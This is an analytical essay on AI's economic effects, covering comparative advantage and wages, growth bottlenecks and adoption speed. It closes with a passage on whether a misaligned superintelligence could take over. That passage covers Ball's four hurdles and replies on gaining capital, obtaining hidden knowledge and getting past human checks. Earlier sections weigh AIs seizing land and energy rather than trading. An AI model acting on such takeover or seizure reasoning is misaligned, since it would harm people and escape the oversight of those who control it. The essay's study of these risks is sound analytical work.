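Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 designs or cook 100 meals, while a human can make 1 design or cook 10 meals, ignoring the cost of ingredients. The AI is 100 times as fast at design and 10 times as fast at cooking.

The best division of work depends on opportunity cost, which is what each side gives up by doing one job instead of another. The AI gives up one design for each meal it cooks, while the human gives up only a tenth of a design. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, and both sides gain from trading at any rate between a tenth of a design and one design per meal.

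| Price of a meal, in designs | What the human earns in an hour of cooking | Time the AI saves by buying those 10 meals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 design, the same as by designing | 5.4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 5 designs | 3 minutes |
| 1 | 10 designs | None |

Below this range the human would do better to design, and above it the AI would do better to cook. Even at the price most favorable to the human, an hour of human work buys 10 designs, which the AI can make in six minutes. An hour of human work therefore earns at most a tenth of what an hour of the AI's time is worth.

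### What copying does to the wage

The example so far has a fixed number of AIs. Suppose instead that anyone can start another copy, which costs *c* dollars an hour to run. Since a copy cooks 100 meals an hour, competition between owners keeps the price of a meal at or below *c*/100, and a human who cooks 10 meals an hour earns at most *c*/10 an hour. That limit is $10 an hour if *c* is $100, and it falls to 10 cents if *c* falls to $1.

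Ricardo's theorem still holds in both cases. The human earns up to ten times as much by cooking as by designing, and trade is better than no trade. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on what they earn from trade. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) makes this point against the writer David Oks. Comparative advantage implies that some human work keeps some value, but it doesn't determine how much value, how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

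A tiny money wage would be harmless if the prices of everything people need fell as fast as wages. Someone who can cook ten meals an hour won't starve just because meals sell for a cent, provided they can get the ingredients. But producing food takes land and energy, which AIs also need. Wages can fall below subsistence only if AI is cheap while something people need to live stays expensive.

Buying human work can also waste materials and time. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) asks at what price you should let a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The AI in the example cooks a meal in 36 seconds, so it would gain nothing by buying a human-cooked meal that took 36 seconds to check.

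### Whether AI stays scarce

The limit of *c*/10 applies only if there are enough AIs to bring the price of their time down to the running cost. If people want more AI than exists, an hour of it will sell for a higher price *p*, and the human can earn up to *p*/10. The argument about wages is therefore largely about whether AI will stay scarce relative to demand.

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that comparative advantage may keep human wages high. Some optimists expect people to keep the tasks that machines can't do. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, for instance, points out that a radiologist still has to talk to patients even if a program reads the X-rays better. Smith's argument is bolder because he assumes that AI will be better than people at every task. But AI needs computing power and human brains don't, so a shortage of chips would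 limit the amount of AI without limiting the number of human workers.

In Smith's example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as the engineer and the human as the doctor yields $2,200, whereas using the AI as the doctor yields $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn elsewhere, which is presumably very little. So the human keeps the medical job despite producing a fifth as much value in it as the AI would. Smith adds that if AI made the average person rich enough, patients might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

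Readers objected that computing power would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that comparative advantage would still matter however abundant computing power became, because a richer society would want more from its AIs, which would keep raising their opportunity cost. This is only partly convincing. The opportunity cost of AI is above zero as long as its supply is limited, but it depends on the least valuable job that AIs are still doing, not the most valuable one. Once there are enough AIs to do all the engineering work worth $2,000 an hour, the next one can see patients. And if another AI costs much less than $2,000 an hour to build and run, investors will keep adding them. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows in a formal model that even a fixed stock of computing power earns a premium only while demand is high enough to use all of it.

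Smith's better reply is that computing power is hard to make. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Still, the supply has grown very fast. The revised version of Trammell and Korinek's 2023 review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, estimates that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, the chips could match all eight billion human brains in about eight years.

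In a preface to the 2026 reprint of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith says more plainly than before that the case for good jobs depends on some restriction on data centres. He favours laws that would stop AI from using too much of the land and energy people need, so his argument is partly a recommendation. A government might be able to keep human work valuable by keeping AI scarce, but it would give up whatever the additional AIs would have produced.

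Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, made a website that divides work between ten humans and ten AIs. Lermen (2025), in *Comparative advantage and AI*, objects that the number of AIs would not stay at ten, and that people need a minimum of food, space and oxygen, which their work might not cover. The humans on Krier's website end up making furniture and giving therapy, which an AI would have no use for. Lermen acknowledges that Krier does not think comparative advantage alone would make things go well. Charles Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, likewise says that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

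### What models of full automation predict

Even if AIs didn't want furniture or therapy, people could sell them to each other. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses this idea to argue that total wages would rise. In his model, AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before. If they could produce more there than they earned outside, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy already efficient. So workers as a group must earn at least as much as before AI.

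Restrepo says the argument breaks down if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He thinks that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents combined would rise in any case. But wages alone could still fall, which would hurt people who own no land. The result also concerns only the total, so workers with particular skills could lose, perhaps suddenly if a better program could replace their skill.

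Each worker's wage in the model settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which is the general version of *p*/10. AIs end up making both designs and meals. If they made only designs and humans made only meals, designs would multiply while the number of meals stayed fixed, until meals were valuable enough to make AI cooking profitable. A meal then costs one design, the highest price humans could get. Their share of national income still falls towards zero. If the economy's computers could do as much work as all its people, wages would be at most half of income, and if they could do 99 times as much, wages would be at most 1 per cent.

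Matthew Barnett takes the problem of scarce resources more seriously in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He uses a standard formula for output, which with illustrative numbers might be:

output = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.35 × *W*^0.05

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (human and artificial), *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *W* is land. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. If AI multiplies the labour force by a thousand and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only 29 per cent, and a 41 per cent improvement in technology would offset that fall.

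The greatest near-term danger to wages is that AIs multiply faster than the buildings and equipment they work with. Over the long run, Barnett expects technology to stop improving, because productivity growing 1 per cent a year would multiply by about 10^129 in 30,000 years. The limited supply of land would then push wages down as AIs kept multiplying. In an economy of humans, starvation eventually stops wages from falling further, but AIs might be able to work for less than it costs to feed a person. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

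Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, and that a lot depends on whether AIs and people are perfect substitutes. One of their models assumes that land's share of income is 5 per cent and that all technical progress goes into improving machines. Wages in that model keep rising if substitutability is below 0.95, where 1 means perfect substitutes, so even a modest preference for human work might be enough to sustain wage growth. Korinek suggests that such a preference might last in childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. But if land is harder to replace than the model assumes, nearly all income eventually goes to landowners.

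Wages may also rise for a long time before they fall. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that automation raises wages while reducing workers' share of income, but only while that share is above a certain level, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. Below that level, a further fall in the share goes with lower wages. In a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then fall and stagnate at a low level as automation nears completion. If so, decades of rising wages would be little evidence of what wages will be when automation is nearly complete. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that some physical jobs might never be automated, because tasks that people find easy, such as handling objects, may take enormous computing power.

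Average pay among employed people could also be misleading. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) presents a model in which total pay can shrink because fewer people have jobs, even while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, gives the most detailed near-term figures. In its most extreme scenario for 2030, wages in office and professional work are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other work are 34 per cent higher. Output is 32 per cent higher, and workers' share of it falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If that share would otherwise have stayed at 60 per cent, total pay is about 1 per cent lower than without AI (1.32 × 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.99), so owners of capital get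 all the extra income. The higher wages in other work, such as that of electricians, depend on the assumption that robots don't advance rapidly before 2030.

Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this being true. It could well be true for people with shares or a generous government. But shares and pensions are claims on what others produce, and are worth something only if somebody enforces them.

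### Byrnes's four habits

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an education in economics makes people worse at thinking about AI that could found companies, do research and learn new jobs by itself. He blames four habits of thought.

Byrnes objects to economists' habit of dividing everything into labour and capital. Factories can produce the AI he has in mind as they produce machine tools, but it behaves more like an ambitious worker, which economists will overlook if they class it as capital. He also objects to their expectation that markets will settle at a stable price. He thinks cheaper AIs would find more work to do, and building more of them would make them cheaper still, so their number would grow explosively. He criticises the use of GDP to measure change, since a cheap invention can transform the world without adding much to GDP. His most important complaint is that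 economists concentrate on mutually beneficial trade and forget that it is sometimes more profitable to kill people and take their property.

The first complaint is a little out of date, because Edhan and Hellman describe artificial labour as labour-like in production and capital-like in accumulation, which is almost exactly what Byrnes wanted. One reader answered the complaint about equilibrium by saying that supply and demand can balance at every moment while both keep growing, and that economists often study growing economies. That reply seems right, though it doesn't show that the growth would be slow. The complaint about killing and taking is harder to answer, because none of the wage models above includes theft.

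### Trade and seizure

Ricardo compared countries that trade with countries that are left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* instead considers a case in which England's dictator conquers Portugal. The dictator would still want the Portuguese to make whatever they were relatively good at, but wouldn't have to pay them for it. Both sides gain from trade only if each owns itself and its land and can refuse a bad offer.

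The running example shows why someone might seize resources rather than trade. Suppose the land and energy that keep one human alive could run one AI instead. The human cooks 10 meals an hour and the AI would cook 100. Trading with the human is better than not trading, but someone who could take the land and energy without losing anything would gain 90 meals an hour. Whether seizure is worthwhile depends on how much it would take to overcome resistance and whether anyone would punish it.

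Horses had no choice because they were property, and their owners could breed fewer of them once engines became cheaper. Demand for horses fell but never disappeared. One reader of the same essay says the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959, and that the number has since risen to about 6.65 million, largely because people enjoy riding.

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *AGI will not make labor worthless* (2025), gives three reasons why people differ from the horses that engines replaced. Engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AIs are not perfect substitutes for people. People can also use new technology to become more productive, and they own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. The first two reasons would weaken as AIs learned to do everything people can. Ownership could protect people much longer, but only if their property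 rights survive.

Conquered peoples are a closer comparison, because they could talk, trade and make agreements. Lermen wrote that Europeans "didn't trade much" with Native Americans, and a reader pointed out that they traded a great deal. Furs and deerskins had large markets, wampum (shell beads) was legal currency for a time in Massachusetts, and colonists bought large tracts of land. Lermen replied that the trade was small compared with the theft. Both can be right, since colonists who profited from trade still took land when they wanted it more than furs and were strong enough to get it. (Disease also killed a very large number of Native Americans, so conquest was not the only cause of their population's decline.) The colonists had courts and contracts among themselves, which suggests that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours.

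In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) says that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land, and he applies the same reasoning to sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and some people argue that a superintelligence with the rest of the solar system to use could easily spare it. Yudkowsky compares this to expecting Bernard Arnault to give you $77, the same fraction of his roughly $170 billion, because he can easily afford it. You couldn't necessarily sell him a biscuit for $77 either, since he can buy biscuits for less elsewhere.

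The comparison assumes that the superintelligence doesn't care about people at all. If it cared even slightly, the small sacrifice needed to spare them would matter a lot, as Yudkowsky accepts. He argues that the size of the solar system gives an indifferent machine no reason to leave Earth alone, and the argument seems sound.

But differences in power don't always prevent trade. A reader of Lermen's post suggests that people would gladly supply mosquitoes with stored blood if the mosquitoes would agree to stop biting. Nobody can make that deal with a mosquito, but people and AIs can already talk to each other. The reader adds that even a very powerful agent will choose trade if it takes fewer resources than extermination. Another reader replies that the agent would have to spend resources on extermination only once but would benefit from the freed land and energy indefinitely.

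People can also lose resources without anyone seizing them. Smith mentions that farms use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving households short, and that cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. In both cases markets sent local resources to richer buyers elsewhere. If AI's owners similarly bid up the price of energy and land, people with only their labour to sell could be unable to afford food, even if nobody broke a contract. Smith expects most governments to prevent this by taxing AI's owners or restricting how much energy AI can use. That would work only if governments could still make the owners and the AIs themselves obey.

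## Economic growth and bottlenecks

The revenue governments could raise from taxing AI's owners would depend on how fast the economy grew. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, which doubles it every 35 years. At 20 per cent a year, which some believers in high returns expect, it would double in less than four years.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) lists inventions that did not change the 2 per cent growth trend, including electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth has stayed near 2 per cent. The economy may have needed all these inventions just to maintain that rate, in which case AI could be the next invention that maintains it. But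 the trend is only about 150 years old. Income per person hardly grew for most of history, so growth has sped up enormously at least once.

### Cowen's half a point

In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview recorded at a 2024 conference, Patel asked Cowen why AI would not bring growth of 20 per cent or more. Cowen began with cost disease. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and slow-changing sectors take a growing share of spending. Cowen guessed that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the American economy, and that more efficient rivals would need about 30 years to replace the institutions that failed to use AI.

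Patel objected that haircuts get more expensive only because barbers are scarce, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand extra workers. Cowen answered that cost disease is only one kind of bottleneck. He expects energy to be scarce, because new nuclear plants could take ten years or more. He also expects a "massive fight" with people who raised their children for a different kind of world. He gave clean water as an example of a problem that intelligence alone doesn't solve, since much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks it even though many people know how to supply it.

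*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) adds drug approval to the list of bottlenecks. Cowen also argues that in some kinds of teamwork the worst performer determines the result, as when a basketball team keeps attacking its opponent's weakest defender. He thinks the weakest member of a team of people and AIs will soon be human, and that much of the AIs' extra ability will therefore be wasted.

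Cowen estimates that AI will raise annual growth by about half a percentage point, which he calls "very much a guess". After 40 years, an economy growing at 2.5 per cent a year would be about 22 per cent larger than one growing at 2 per cent. He thinks that would transform the world, although few people would notice the difference in any one year.

The slow sectors alone can't explain a growth figure as low as 2.5 per cent. If half the economy kept growing at 2 per cent, the other half would need to grow at only 3 per cent to produce that total. So Cowen must also expect AI to add just one percentage point to annual growth in the sectors that adopt it quickly, even though he believes the machines will be both clever and conscientious.

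Mowshowitz accuses Cowen of a "Lump of Intelligence" fallacy. The name comes from the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is only so much work to do, so every new worker takes somebody's job. Mowshowitz thinks Cowen similarly treats the demand for intelligence as fixed, when people would find new uses for cheap intelligence. He accepts that energy could become a bottleneck, but points out that the economy would have to grow a great deal before energy ran short.

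Cowen's argument needs only that each extra unit of intelligence be worth less when nothing else increases, which is a much weaker assumption than fixed demand. But he takes it far enough that, when Patel asked what would happen if the world's population doubled, he was not sure that growth would change noticeably. The economist Charles Jones, whom Cowen had just cited as an expert on growth, has a model in which more people means more ideas and faster growth. Cowen calls it too much of a one-factor model.

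The AI chapter of Cowen's *The Marginal Revolution* (2026) is about the methods of economics and gives no figure for growth, so it does not revise his forecast. Cowen expects marginalism, the study of what one more unit of something is worth, to look like a historical curiosity within 20 years. One machine-learning model of share prices, for example, uses 360,000 variables and makes errors 55 per cent smaller than a standard model with six. His prediction about marginalism is in slight tension with his own case against explosive growth, which is marginalist. In May 2026 he was still forecasting growth of 2.5 per cent, according to *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

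### How easily one input replaces another

Economists describe the disagreement between Cowen and Mowshowitz with a formula for output. Let *X* be cognitive work and *Z* everything else, such as energy, buildings, physical work and official permission, with today's amount of each equal to 1. Then output is

*Y* = (½*X*^ρ + ½*Z*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can substitute for the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If cognitive work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to everything else, buyers increase their relative use of it by about σ per cent. The table shows output when *Z* stays at 1.

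| Cognitive work (*X*) | σ = 0.3 (ρ = −2.33) | σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | σ = 1 (ρ close to 0) | σ = 2 (ρ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When ρ is −1, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/*X*), so even unlimited thinking only doubles output. When ρ is ½, a hundredfold increase in thinking gives (½ × 10 + ½)², or about 30 times as much output. The columns differ little when thinking only doubles, so nobody could learn much about the bottom rows from a small increase.

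The share of income earned by cognitive work also depends on ρ. It starts at 50 per cent and, after a hundredfold increase in cognitive work, falls to 1 per cent if ρ is −1 or rises to 91 per cent if ρ is ½. Cowen's argument fits the first case and Mowshowitz's the second, in which people find so many new uses for cheaper thinking that they spend more on it in total.

The formula can also be used to quantify cost disease. If ρ is −1, cognitive work grows by 10 per cent a year and everything else grows by 2 per cent, output grows by 6 per cent a year at first. Its growth rate falls to about 4.6 per cent after ten years, 3.4 per cent after twenty and 2.8 per cent after thirty, as the slow half takes up a growing share of spending. Growth drifts back towards the old rate, but stays well above Cowen's forecast for decades.

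### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the bottleneck argument. It treats production as a long list of essential tasks and calls the scarce ones weak links. The idea goes back to an economist's model named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and would have done so however well the other parts worked.

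Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines nearly always find values below 1, and a review of many of them puts the average at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also looked at what American businesses pay for the use of computers. The share of income going to computers rose to about 4.3 per cent in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0, although computing power has grown enormously. This is probably the best evidence against Mowshowitz's reply, since computing became vastly cheaper and its new uses did not grow fast enough to make up for the fall in price. But those computers needed people to direct them. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a person still has to decide which matrix a computer should invert, however fast it does so.

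If machines could do a share *s* of the economy's work in unlimited amounts, while people did the rest as before, output would rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by at most about 2 per cent at any σ up to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of the economy, and find that unlimited amounts of it would raise output by about 18 per cent. This result depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and with σ at 0.75 output more than triples. Even at 0.3, automating 95 per cent of all tasks would multiply output by about 3.6, after which the remaining 5 per cent would limit further growth.

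Those calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, but machines keep taking over new ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. So they built a second model, in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks.

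If machines keep improving at their average historical rate, growth in this model reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must leave out some physical limit at that point. But even a model built to show how bottlenecks slow growth produces explosive growth once the bottlenecks are removed.

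Jones and Tonetti's inputs are uncertain. They estimated the share of tasks that machines had taken over in each period by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". ChatGPT's estimates were 33 per cent for 1950 and 81 per cent for 2023. They also assume that new ideas get much harder to find, so that each time the stock of ideas doubles, sustaining the same percentage growth rate takes eight times as much research. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that AI might change this relationship by helping scientists search and combine earlier work.

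### Low forecasts and explosive ones

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist, made one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on productivity in 2024. He estimated that AI would take over about 4.6 per cent of the economy's work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14 per cent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year instead.

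*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes a similar calculation. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, and cognitive work is 60 per cent of the economy, output rises by 18 per cent. That is about 27 times Acemoglu's figure. Neither calculation is much use for predicting the effects of superintelligence. Acemoglu was forecasting how the AI of the time would affect existing tasks, and a one-off saving, however large, can't produce growth that keeps accelerating.

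Explosive-growth models assume that machines can do all the work, including making more machines. In Jones and Tonetti's starting figures, the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, and capital is worth 2.5 years of output. Capital then grows by 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. Today a country that builds machines much faster than this soon runs short of people to operate them. If the machines needed no operators, output could grow as fast as the stock of machines.

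An invention that doubled the output of each unit of capital would raise growth from 3 to 11 per cent, and a fourfold improvement would raise it to 27 per cent. The larger economy could also pay for more research, which would improve the machines again. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI reviewed models of this type in 2023. They found a tenfold acceleration in growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of it. The 11 and 27 per cent figures leave out land and raw materials, and AI chips need replacing much sooner than factories do.

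Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because it puts automation earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found much lower expectations when it surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median answer in every group was 2.5 per cent. When asked to suppose that AI would outdo people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts still expected only about 4 per cent. They are presumably assuming that bottlenecks of some kind will last, since 4 per cent is small compared with what models of explosive growth predict.

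### When machines can build the scarce input

The table above holds everything except cognitive work at 1. That assumption is reasonable for the next month but not for the next twenty years, because people build more of whatever is scarce and profitable. If cognitive work rises a hundredfold and everything else rises tenfold, output rises about 18-fold with σ at 0.5, and more than 13-fold even with σ at 0.3. If both rise a hundredfold, output also rises a hundredfold, whatever σ is. So where substitution is poor, the growth of the scarce input matters more than the exact value of σ.

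Capable machines could help to make some scarce inputs, such as power stations, laboratories and robots. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has new ideas improve machines equally across all tasks, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that investors can increase, which would directly ease the shortage of human labour. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building the model.

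Patel reminded Cowen that China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 a head. It could copy factories and power stations that already existed elsewhere, which a country at the technological frontier can't do. But the example shows that people can multiply physical capital very quickly when they know what to build and the government lets them. A superintelligence might supply the knowledge, but the government wouldn't necessarily allow the building.

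Estimates of σ from past data are also a poor guide to how well machines will eventually replace other inputs. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big improvement came decades later, after engineers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. An estimate of substitution from the early years would have been too low for the long run.

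Other parts of *Z* can't be increased by building. Machines can't make more land or shorten a trial that must legally last two years. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) repeats a remark by Aghion and others that AI may help the fishermen without changing what is in the pond, meaning that there may be few good ideas left to find. Past elasticities therefore seem a fair guide to the early years of advanced AI, when people still control most of the other inputs, but they are much less informative about an economy in which machines run the building sites.

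### What has changed so far

By late 2026 AI could prove some of the hardest theorems in mathematics, but everyday economic life had changed fairly little. Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

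The profit figures are harder to explain if returns to intelligence are high. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before, although the models had improved greatly. However, the survey counts companies with any effect, so it would miss a company whose gain had grown from 1 per cent to 10. Competition can also force companies to pass their gains on to customers as lower prices, leaving profits unchanged.

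Productivity figures are still too noisy to show whether AI is speeding up growth. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* notes that American productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, and asks whether that was a lasting change or a blip. One quarter at that rate raises output per hour by only about 1.2 per cent, and quarterly figures have often swung that far up or down without AI.

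AI has added to spending, but mostly through building data centres, which would happen whether or not the finished product proved useful. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2025. Goldman Sachs economists put the net contribution at zero, because GDP counts only what a country produces and much of the equipment was imported.

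Little change in employment is weak evidence for limited returns to intelligence, because the experts and AI company staff surveyed forecast only small declines in labour force participation by 2030, even with substantial advances in AI. It is stronger evidence against the prediction that mass unemployment would follow as soon as machines could pass professional exams.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap between ability and economic effect to slow adoption, which they argue takes decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They had studied about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases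 and swamped doctors with false alarms.

The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most careful ones. In one survey, 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor. Another survey found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. A general-purpose system that understands plain language is much easier to adopt than a specialised program, because a doctor can consult it much as she would a colleague.

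Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many people can use a technology without using it much. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The implied gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which means that AI saved about a quarter of the time during those hours. If a better model had saved half the time, the gain would still have been at most 1.75 per cent. While people use AI so little, even a large improvement in the models hardly shows in national statistics.

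The two sides are partly answering different questions. National output depends on what the average hospital, school and building firm does, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to look at slow adopters when the subject is growth. The AI Futures Project is mainly interested in AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. It notes that the laboratories are lightly regulated and already use their own models, and that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. An organisation with a much better AI system could gain a lead over others before the average firm had adopted one.

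Since then Narayanan and Kapoor have made it clearer that their argument is about delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This chasm is a matter of ability rather than delay, so if it lasts, faster adoption would not close it.

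### Telling delay from low returns

Slow adoption and low returns would both lead to disappointing growth for now, so a few more years of weak productivity figures would not show which was the cause. Cowen says electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and he expects AI to spread faster. An earlier answer would have to come from studying organisations that have already adopted AI.

Suppose a large insurer has spent three years rebuilding its work around AI, and now gives a much better model to half its offices, chosen at random. Everything else stays the same, so the difference in performance between the two halves measures the returns to intelligence. If delay is the main obstacle, the offices with the better model should pull well ahead. If returns are low, the two halves should perform about equally, and other firms would gain little by catching up. An experiment with today's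 models would not show what happens far beyond human ability, but repeating it with each new model could show whether the gains were shrinking.

New companies offer a similar comparison, because they have no old routines to change. If habit and bureaucracy are the only things holding AI back, start-ups that use it from the beginning should grow quickly by taking business from older firms, at least in industries where the law allows them to compete. If start-ups run into the same limits as older firms, habit and bureaucracy are probably not the main problem.

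Comparisons between countries might help too. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) describes surveys in which American workers were more likely than workers elsewhere to use generative AI, and American users spent more of their working time on it. If productivity growth depends on adoption, American productivity should now pull further ahead. But output per hour has been growing faster in the United States than elsewhere since the mid-1990s, so researchers would need to find a change in that difference in growth rates.

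Prices could show which bottlenecks will last. If AI makes electricity scarce, electricity prices should rise, and builders should respond with new power stations. If prices then fall as supply grows, that would support the view that people or machines can remove the bottleneck, while prices that stay high for decades would support Cowen's view. If AI gets cheaper every year and the share of income that goes to it still rises long after most firms have adopted it, σ is probably above 1 for this kind of work. A rising share today would be much weaker evidence, because spending on any new technology goes up while people are still buying it for the first time.

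## From greater ability to control over others

A machine would not have to transform the economy before seizing power. Coups usually succeed or fail within days, and a country's growth rate has little to do with the outcome. The better reasons for doubting that a superintelligence could take over concern what it would need to acquire first.

### Ball's four hurdles

Ball argues that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, would fail to take over the world even without any safeguards. It would need capital, as well as knowledge that people deliberately hide. It would have to deal with complex systems, such as economies, that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict, and it would keep running into procedures that require a person's approval. Because of these obstacles combined, Ball calls an AI catastrophe on that scale "highly unlikely"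 and rejects bans on AI development, though he doesn't claim that any single obstacle would stop a superintelligence.

In an interview summarised in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025), Ball gave the further reason that AI can act on the physical world only through equipment, and that replacing a country's equipment takes decades.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* addresses each hurdle. On capital, it mentions Truth Terminal, an AI agent that built up more than a million dollars in cryptocurrency by promoting a token on social media. On hidden knowledge, it cites a 2026 survey in which 48 per cent of employees admitted uploading sensitive company or customer information to chatbots. On human checks, it says that no prison could hold a prisoner cleverer than all its guards and designers combined.

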